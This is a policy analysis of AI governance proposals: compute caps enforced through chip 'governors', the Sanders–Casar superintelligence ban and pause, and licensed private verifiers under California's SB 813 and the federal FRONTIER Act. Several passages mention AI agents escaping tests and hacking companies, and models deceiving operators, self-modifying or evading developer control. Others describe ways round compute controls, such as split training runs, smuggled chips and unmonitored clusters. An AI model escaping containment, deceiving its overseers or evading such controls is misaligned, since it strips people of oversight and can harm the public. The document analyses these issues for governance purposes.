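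### How quickly the caps lose their meaning

Training runs approached the cap of 10^27 operations soon after Aguirre set it. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, or half the cap. Companies often keep their totals secret, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out, so a training run may already have passed the cap.

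Hardware that can reach the cap already exists. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. At 2 × 10^25 operations per run, the site would reach the cap of 10^27 in a little over two months. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to less than a week. The cap would therefore restrict the largest developers, as Aguirre intends.

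Better algorithms are a bigger problem. The drafters of the 2025 treaty worked with a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that range from that figure up to a factor of 60. If the factor is *r*, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take only 10^25 after

ln(100) / ln(r) years.

That is a little over four years if *r* is 3 and less than 14 months if *r* is 60. Aguirre's figure of 2.5, from research on image recognition, gives about five years. The computing power needed for the same ability would take half as long to drop below 10^26, where the safe harbour for small systems could apply.

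The cap itself would do little to slow this trend. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Unlike the 2025 draft treaty, Aguirre's design has no general restriction on research into more efficient training. Developers who could no longer build bigger models would have even more reason to do this research.

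A second source of erosion is computation after training, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes can greatly change a model's risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found that none imposed a duty on such computation, so Aguirre's speed cap and reporting rule go further than current law. They still allow a great deal of it. A system running at the maximum speed for a month would use about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly a quarter of the total cap.

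The speed cap also weakens as chips improve in ways that operations per second don't measure, such as faster memory. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. By that measure, the same number of operations per second supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

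In *How can we ensure AI safety going forward?*, Aguirre concedes that rules based on compute "won't work forever". An agency could lower the caps to offset better algorithms, and if compute stopped being informative, governments could switch to rules based on capability and risk. The caps would have provided some time until then. But lowering them would be politically difficult. If the agency cut the training cap to a third each year to match the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10^26 by the second year, well below the compute used to train Grok 4. Companies could not train replacements for products they already sold unless their own algorithms had improved as much.

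### Enforcement through chips

Aguirre's example of how the United States could begin has four steps:

1. For reasons of national security, the executive branch asks companies that are based in the country, do business there or use American-made chips to stop training runs above the cap. It can withdraw the request if other countries do not cooperate.
2. Within about a year, developers must register every run above 10^25 operations.
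3. Chip makers add controls to their products. A tightly connected cluster that can perform 10^18 operations a second keeps working only with regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips.
4. The agency receives reports of the total computation and compares them with its register to find undeclared runs.

About 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in the third step, as would about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth $5 million. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. The governor would license a certain amount of computation, and the chip would stop when it had used this up unless the governor renewed the license. A chip could also connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.

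The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

As under the 2025 draft treaty, new chips would be easier to control than chips already sold. Aguirre believes that current chips have the hardware for a first version of these controls, and that software updates could supply much of the rest. But an owner who planned to break the law would have good reason not to install the updates. More robust controls would require new generations of chips.

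Aguirre claims that enforcement needs only a handful of companies, but this is truer of chip makers than of chip owners. Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading laboratories, so other firms must hold it. Laboratories also rent compute, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX leases some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The governor would see how much computation a data centre performed but would have no direct access to data or models. A developer could therefore split one training run between two firms that lease out compute and register it as two smaller runs. To catch this, the agency would need chips that produced a signed record of which model they had trained, a control that Aguirre lists as possible.

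Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no official records. Suppose a group obtained 10,000 H100s that no governor could reach. At 10^15 operations a second each, the chips would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, but only 12 days to reach 10^25. They would therefore pose little threat to the cap at first. But if algorithmic progress cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, then after four years the same chips could take only about two weeks to produce a model equal to those the cap originally banned.

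Developers could also avoid the governor by spreading training over many small clusters, each below the limit. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but skilled operators might disguise the traffic. An American governor also would not hold keys to the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. This gap gives a domestic scheme some time, but controlling foreign chips would require an international agreement.

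Within the country, whoever controlled the licences could shut off a competitor's or critic's computing power. Aguirre acknowledges that this arrangement looks much like nationalising computation, but he considers it safer than a merger between governments and AI companies that would put the most powerful systems themselves under state control. He suggests requiring several governors to agree before a cluster can run, which would make abuse harder if they were independent of each other.

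### The benefits the caps would delay

Any cap could delay or prevent some medicines and scientific discoveries. Aguirre calls this "a real cost" but thinks it is smaller than it looks. He argues that companies have barely begun to exploit existing systems, and that many of the most useful scientific models are narrow and need little compute. A developer could also spend half of its permitted computation on general training and the other half on making the model superhuman in one field. If some benefits did require AGI, humanity could wait until someone knew how to build it safely, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

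The argument depends on how much each year of delay would improve safety. If AGI could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous will expect a delay to achieve that easily, but someone who expects little safety progress during a pause may not. People who would die during the delay also have a reason to object to Aguirre's claim that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards.

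He intends the ban on systems above the caps to be temporary, but it ends only when countries agree to lift it. A major power that was behind in AI could therefore prolong the ban even after a developer had shown how to build a safe system above the caps.

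## A statutory ban on superintelligence

Aguirre would let countries agree to lift his ban on the largest systems. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, want a ban with no end date. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to build superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on other advanced models and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide how that work could resume.

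Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee, and neither had become law by December. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, they will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

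### "Match or exceed" becomes "exceeds"

The definition of superintelligence narrowed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that only match human performance. The introduced bill covers only systems that outperform humans, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' press release for the introduction, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has similar wording to the bill.

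| | Summary of 3 September | Introduced bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds that of humans | Exceeds that of humans |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Modification | Includes systems that people could easily modify to reach this level | No mention in the reports |
| Power | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

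A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either the performance test or the power test. To see how the new wording changes the performance test, suppose a court divides cognitive work into ten domains. A model beats people in four of them, equals them in three and does worse in the other three. It matches or exceeds human performance in seven domains, which is probably a "broad range", so the ban described in the September summary would cover it. It exceeds human performance in only four, so it would not count as superintelligence under the performance test in the introduced bill. Most researchers would still call this model an AGI.

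The introduced bill therefore leaves some room for a lawful AGI, but perhaps not much. A model that does an accountant's work equally well but a thousand times faster arguably exceeds the accountant's performance. If speed counts, nearly every AGI would be illegal. Neither wording settles whether the model has to beat an average adult or a specialist.

S. 2938 has a similar "match or exceed" test, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, but uses it to help determine what federal officials must study. An overly broad definition in that bill would waste some of their time, but in a criminal statute it could send someone to prison.

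In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead described superintelligence as AI that goes beyond people's ability to control it or turn it off. This definition is closer to the danger that worries him, since a highly capable system that always obeys a shutdown command may be safer than a less capable one that resists. But it would be harder to apply, because testers can't be sure that people will keep control of a model in every situation after release.

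### Models already on the market

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the September wording, a prosecutor could have used Brockman's remark as evidence against OpenAI. The remark would be weaker evidence under the introduced bill, because a system can qualify as AGI without exceeding human performance. Under either version, executives would have a good reason to stop making such claims.

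The constitutional rule against retroactive punishment would protect a company from being punished for building a banned model before the law took effect, but not for selling it afterwards. The ban covers deployment as well as development, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it also covers acquiring and distributing a banned system, so a business that obtained its own copy could also break the law.

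The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This provision may matter more for current models. The characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign the department would watch for.

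The difference matters because a model can have these abilities long before it becomes an AGI. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. If that counts as an ability to deceive humans, the precursor ban could remove most chatbots from the market, whatever the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors probably mean a model that deceives its operators for its own purposes, and a statute should specify that.

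### The ban, the pause and the permits

The bill combines three rules that apply to different systems and last for different periods.

| Rule | Systems covered | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Superintelligence, with related limits on precursor systems | Nobody may develop or deploy them | None, unless Congress repeals it |
| Pause | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | No training, modification or fine-tuning, and no deployment of unreleased systems | When the department is fully staffed and has made its safety rules |
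| Approval regime | The same advanced systems, after the pause | Developers need a charter, and each system needs approval before public deployment | None |

The pause would take effect immediately. Its threshold of 10^25 operations matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in S. 2938. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about 28 hours, so the pause would stop almost all serious work on frontier models.

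Released models could stay in use, but their developers could not modify them. The Standard mentions no exception for repairs. Without one, a company that discovered a way to trick its model into giving dangerous advice could add a separate filter but could not retrain the model to refuse. Congress could easily solve this by letting developers make changes that only reduce risk.

The Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, so it could keep pace with more efficient training. This would be faster than the joint resolution that S. 2938 requires, but it would also let a Secretary who dislikes the law raise the threshold until the law covers hardly anyone.

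It is unclear how long the pause would last, because neither Stan nor The Standard mentions a deadline, and "fully staffed" could mean having a few senior officials or filling every post. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its creation in 2002, but Congress assembled it mostly from existing agencies. A new AI department would have to recruit specialists and then write rules for a technology that few officials understand. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department. A president who opposed the pause could end it early by quickly filling the department with people who would approve weak rules. A list of the required posts and rules would make both tactics harder.

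### The powers of the department

Once the pause ended, a developer that wanted to train a large model would go through several steps:

1. It obtains a charter from the department, which any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need.
2. It submits a plan before development begins.
3. The department monitors the model at every stage and inspects it for dangerous capabilities.
4. If inspectors find such a capability, the department supervises its removal. It can also order the developer to disconnect the model from the internet, modify it or disable it.
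5. The developer needs final approval before it releases the model to the public.

If the model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction. A board of AI experts would advise the department throughout.

This is much more power than Scherer or the sponsors of S. 2938 would give an agency, and it begins before training. Oversight is weakest between training and release. Roll Call describes final approval as a condition of public deployment, so a developer might use a new model internally for months before needing approval. Inspectors could still intervene, because the ban and the monitoring apply throughout development, but they would have to find the problem themselves.

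Removing a capability is also hard to verify. A developer can train a model to stop showing a capability without erasing the knowledge behind it, and someone else may be able to restore it with a little more training. The September definition dealt with this by including systems that people could easily modify. Destroying a model means deleting every copy of its weights, which officials could not do once the developer had published them.

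### Prison and the corporate death penalty

People who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences apply to some company decision-makers and to individuals who do not work for a company. According to The Standard, others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, so a junior engineer would probably face a ban rather than prison.

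Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would have to show that an executive recognised a serious chance that the model was superintelligent and went ahead without good reason, but not that the executive knew it was. Internal test results and warnings from staff would be the obvious evidence. This standard would let prosecutors punish wilful blindness, but it might also discourage executives from requesting tests whose results could be used against them. The department's own inspections would reduce that temptation.

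The sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide describes a milder penalty in the introduced bill, under which a company would lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. The difference would matter most to a company like Google, which could still run a search engine if it lost only its AI charter, but would have to close businesses unrelated to the offence if it were dissolved.

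As in Aguirre's design, the threat of prison could deter directors where fines and damages would not. According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties also apply to attempts, which is essential because a trial would do little good after an uncontrollable system had escaped.

### Fair notice in criminal law

A criminal ban is open to the objection that it is unconstitutionally vague, which a licensing rule mostly avoids. Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, a federal criminal law is void if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or that police and prosecutors can decide arbitrarily whom to charge.

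The closest precedent for critics is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for certain crimes, including any that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime, with no reliable way to estimate its risk and no clear rule about how much risk was enough. A jury in a superintelligence trial could face similar problems, because it would need a way to measure human performance across cognitive domains and a rule for counting those domains. If the defence's experts listed 40 domains and the prosecution's listed 12, whether a model was legal might depend on which list the jury accepted.

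Supporters could cite the same decision in reply. The court objected to judging the risk of an imaginary crime but did not cast doubt on laws that apply a general standard of risk to a defendant's actual conduct, and a superintelligence trial would concern a real model. The recklessness requirement also helps, because courts are more willing to uphold an imprecise law if the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind. A developer that had told the department everything and received its approval would also be hard to convict of ignoring the risk.

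The objection is serious in borderline cases, such as a model that is much better than people at most office work but cannot plan for more than a day. It is weak against the pause, because a developer can count operations and tell whether they reach the 10^25 threshold. The power test is also vague, though less so than in the September summary, which covered systems capable of "undermining" the US government. That might have included a model that could write effective propaganda. The press release for the introduced bill mentions only overthrowing the government.

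Congress could reduce the problem further by making it a crime to train or run a model without the department's approval, or to disobey its order to stop. The department would then decide whether a particular model was superintelligent, and the developer could contest the decision before anyone faced prison. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because a developer could keep going until it was ordered to stop. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas anyone who builds a nuclear weapon knows what it is supposed to do.

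### The case for the ban

The sponsors' best argument is that developers have promised to stop in dangerous circumstances, but nobody can make them keep the promise. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. If only one company keeps its promise, it may lose customers to a rival. A law would stop all American developers at once, so a company would lose less by being careful.

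The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and hacked other companies, make this argument more urgent. They show that developers can lose control of models well below superintelligence, though not that anyone is about to build it. It is reasonable to want better control before the models become more capable. Casar also argues that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk.

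Some AI laboratory employees support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. Their support is notable because the bill could threaten their jobs, but a few signatures do not show what most of their colleagues think.

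Not all safety advocates support the ban either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### China, Washington and lost benefits

Opponents of sweeping restrictions often argue that China would continue developing AI while the United States stopped. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill instructs the AI department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and makes export controls and coordination with allies part of US policy. But Congress cannot make a reluctant president negotiate well, and President Trump opposes international control of AI.

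Sanders points to Ronald Reagan, who reached a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The precedent supports talking to a rival, but it is a poor match for the bill, which would make American developers stop before China had agreed to anything. The 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy missiles, and the United States did not destroy its own first in the hope that the Soviet Union would follow. Supporters can reply that an uncontrollable superintelligence would be useless to whichever country built it, and that China would find an American proposal more credible if the United States had already accepted the limits. This reply works for the permanent ban but is less convincing for the pause, because models just above 10^25 operations are controllable enough to be useful to an army or a business.

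An American developer could also try to move abroad. Export controls on chips would make this harder, and similar laws in other countries would close off some destinations. The campaign group ControlAI has said it is working on such bans with legislators outside Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Until other countries pass them, the bill may push some researchers out of reach of its inspectors.

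Conservatives have raised a different concern, about political control of AI. In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, written before the sponsors released the bill's text, Justin Haskins accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but fears a cabinet department that could decide which models may exist. He warns that officials could favour companies with political connections or use safety rules to promote a cause. AI increasingly affects how people get information, so control over models could become a form of control over public debate. Haskins sees an advantage in leaving more regulation to the states, because a mistake or regulatory capture in one state would not affect the whole country.

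This argument is good for ordinary harms, where states can try different rules and copy the ones that work, but poor for superintelligence, because a system that escaped from a laboratory in the most lenient state would endanger all the others. The fear of political abuse remains, and the bill increases it by putting the department under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The department's advisory board can give independent advice but cannot stop the secretary from revoking a critic's charter. Judges could prevent this if the statute gave companies a quick appeal and required the department to publish its reasons.

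The last major drawback is that people would lose benefits from AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. Narrow scientific models such as AlphaFold use far less compute than the threshold, so their developers could continue their work. But the permanent ban has no exception for a superintelligence that someone could prove safe. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to repeal or amend the law to allow one.

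A permanent ban therefore needs a stronger justification than Aguirre's delay. If each year without AGI led to the deaths of about 0.4% of the people alive today, as in the earlier example, a ban that delayed it for 20 years would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 7 or 8 percentage points to save as many of those people as died because of the delay. Many supporters would say it easily does. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem within a decade should prefer a ban that expires unless Congress renews it.

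### Proposals aimed at self-improvement

Two other Democrats have focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next one. Representative Ro Khanna of California has planned a Human Control Over AI Act, and Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a policy framework. Neither proposal has legal force. Khanna also wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, a more modest goal than the worldwide ban that Sanders and Casar seek.

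The reason to focus on this process is speed. Suppose a developer takes 12 months to build a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The second model would take eight months and the third a little over five. If the pattern continued, every later generation would arrive within 36 months of the start. An annual review of a compute threshold would be far too slow, and officials might have only weeks to test a model before its successor was ready.

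A rule against recursive self-improvement could apply before any system exceeded human performance. Inspectors would look at how a company did its research, including who chose the experiments and who approved the changes, and would not have to compare the model with people in every domain. It would be difficult to decide how much help from AI is too much. A program that corrects an engineer's code contributes to the next model, and so does an agent that designs the whole training run without supervision. A rule might require a person to approve each major change, but an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day provides very little control. A rule against self-improvement would also not cover a superintelligence that human researchers built without much help from AI.

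Sanders and Casar address some of the same issues. Their list of precursor characteristics includes self-modification, and Casar says the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. If that provision is as broad as he suggests, it may restrict the laboratories well before the ban on superintelligence does.

The midterms improved the prospects for all these ideas, but none is likely to become law soon. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original co-sponsor of the House bill, wants Democrats to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress. They would have to reintroduce the bill. Even if every Democrat voted for it, supporters would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

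## Private verifiers licensed by government

The department that Sanders and Casar propose would have to compete with AI companies for specialists. Other designs would have private firms do most of the inspecting. Officials would license these firms and revoke the licence of any that inspected badly. California enacted a voluntary version in September 2026, and a bill in the House of Representatives would make a stricter version compulsory for the largest developers.

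### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government licenses several private regulators in the same field and sets the results it expects from them. Each company must choose and pay one of these regulators but can switch later. Because the regulators compete for clients, they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of checking, including ways that use AI.

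Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made the choice voluntary and added a reward:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may seek a certificate from any of them. The body publishes its own safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
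3. While the certificate lasts, victims cannot sue the developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

Ball wants this safe harbour because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to control misuse of a technology with so many uses. Similarly, a fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also leaves the developer liable for its own use of a model, so people could still sue if a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded them. This limit is sensible for AGI, but it means that a developer worried mainly about losing control of its own agents would gain few legal benefits from a certificate.

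Private regulators might compete for clients by being lenient. Ball argues that a careful company has a reason to avoid a lax regulator, because all of a regulator's clients lose their protection if it loses its licence. Suppose the protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer and a lenient regulator costs $5 million less than a strict one. Choosing the strict regulator would save the developer money only if the lenient one's chance of losing its licence that year were more than 2.5 percentage points higher.

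Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it if half the industry would lose its protection on the same day. American officials have faced a similar problem with accounting firms. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large ones remained, and losing another would have left many companies struggling to find an auditor.

Ball would apply the system to companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models constantly and a threshold that identifies the frontier today will eventually cover small firms. He also expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments can. This seems likely among friendly countries, but a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to admit an inspector with an American licence.

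### What California kept

California's SB 813 started with much the same exchange. Fathom was the bill's source, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Another draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered weaker protection. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the victim could present evidence that it had not.

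Neither protection remained in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

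California therefore kept the licensed verifiers and dropped most of the reward for using them. An audit might help persuade a jury that a developer was careful. It could also hurt the developer, because the victim's lawyer might obtain the report and show that the developer ignored warnings in it. Reputation and pressure from customers may still lead developers to hire IVOs, and other laws could require audits in future.

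Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws will have to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign an employee who was responsible for the matter under review at the client company within the previous 12 months. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year.

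### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026, and the bill was introduced on 23 July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. It had not become law by December, and like the others it will lapse when the current Congress ends.

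The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a training run. Its duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
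|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor, and normally report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

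Companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of those below. A company must meet both financial tests to move up, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. It would need neither a safety framework nor an outside auditor, even if it was closer to AGI than anyone else. Congress could fix this by letting high spending alone qualify a company for the top tier.

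For companies in that tier, the IVO's work explicitly includes internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. The reporting duty is also broader than the EU's in that a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it causes harm. A developer would therefore have to report an escape that its engineers stopped before it did harm. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that an agent that briefly left its test environment was never out of control.

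The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in ways that are not publicly available
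- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition might not cover a model that stole $2 billion through a million small frauds. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a military AGI project could fall outside it.

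The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator who wants more power, and it answers Ball's worry that a fixed threshold will cover more and more firms. For compute, though, the power to lower the threshold would be more useful. The bill tells the official to consider improvements in algorithms, but if those let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them.

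### Benefits against risks

An IVO assesses whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines by comparing the risk with the model's benefits. If B is the anticipated benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, the model passes when

B > p × L.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $80 billion in benefits but estimates a 1% chance that it will cause an accident that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, somewhat below the figure US agencies use, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. If another IVO estimates the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes. Nobody can measure such a small probability for a new kind of system, so a developer would have good reason to look for an optimistic verifier.

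The test also favours the most ambitious projects. A company that expects its AGI to cure cancer can claim enormous benefits, which would justify a correspondingly large risk. Those benefits would go partly to the company and its customers, while strangers would bear much of the risk.

The definition also does not require every precaution worth taking. In the second calculation, a $1 billion safeguard might halve the expected loss to $25 billion. A court in a negligence case could well find a company careless for leaving it out, but the model passes the bill's test without it because the benefits already exceed the risk. Congress could also require developers to take any precaution that clearly costs less than the harm it prevents.

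### Licensing and revocation

An applicant for an IVO licence would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with technical change. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels would advise on these decisions. The government would thus have to judge the verifier's methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from the private sector.

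The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model that the IVO had verified failed to keep risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is well designed because it gives the IVO a reason to document problems.

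Unlike Ball's proposal, the bill does not protect certified developers from lawsuits. A developer whose IVO lost its licence would lose no such protection and could hire another IVO. The bill therefore lacks Ball's main defence against a race to the bottom.

The IVO itself would get the protection. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital group that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue an IVO even if the IVO had knowingly lied about the model. The IVO could still lose its licence, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. Some immunity may be necessary to attract IVOs, since few small firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster. But IVOs would then have much less to lose from a careless report than the public would.

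It is also unclear what happens if a developer does little about a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted report. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not list failure to carry out the IVO's recommendations among the violations that lead to fines. The Under Secretary might make some corrections mandatory by regulation. Otherwise, a developer could disclose that its safeguards were inadequate and keep using the model until the danger justified an emergency order.

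The largest developers' duty to hire an IVO would probably begin more than 18 months after enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the duty would start at least a year after the first IVO with spare capacity received its licence. If no suitable firm applied, the duty would never begin.

### One emergency, from referral to court

The emergency power would not depend on an IVO. The Secretary of Commerce could use it against any frontier developer, including one in the lowest tier. Suppose, however, that an IVO discovers that a company's unreleased research model has been breaking into hospital networks, and decides that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets out the following process:

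1. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that stops or restricts the model's development, deployment or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
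4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.
6. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. A judge may overturn it if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but it stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

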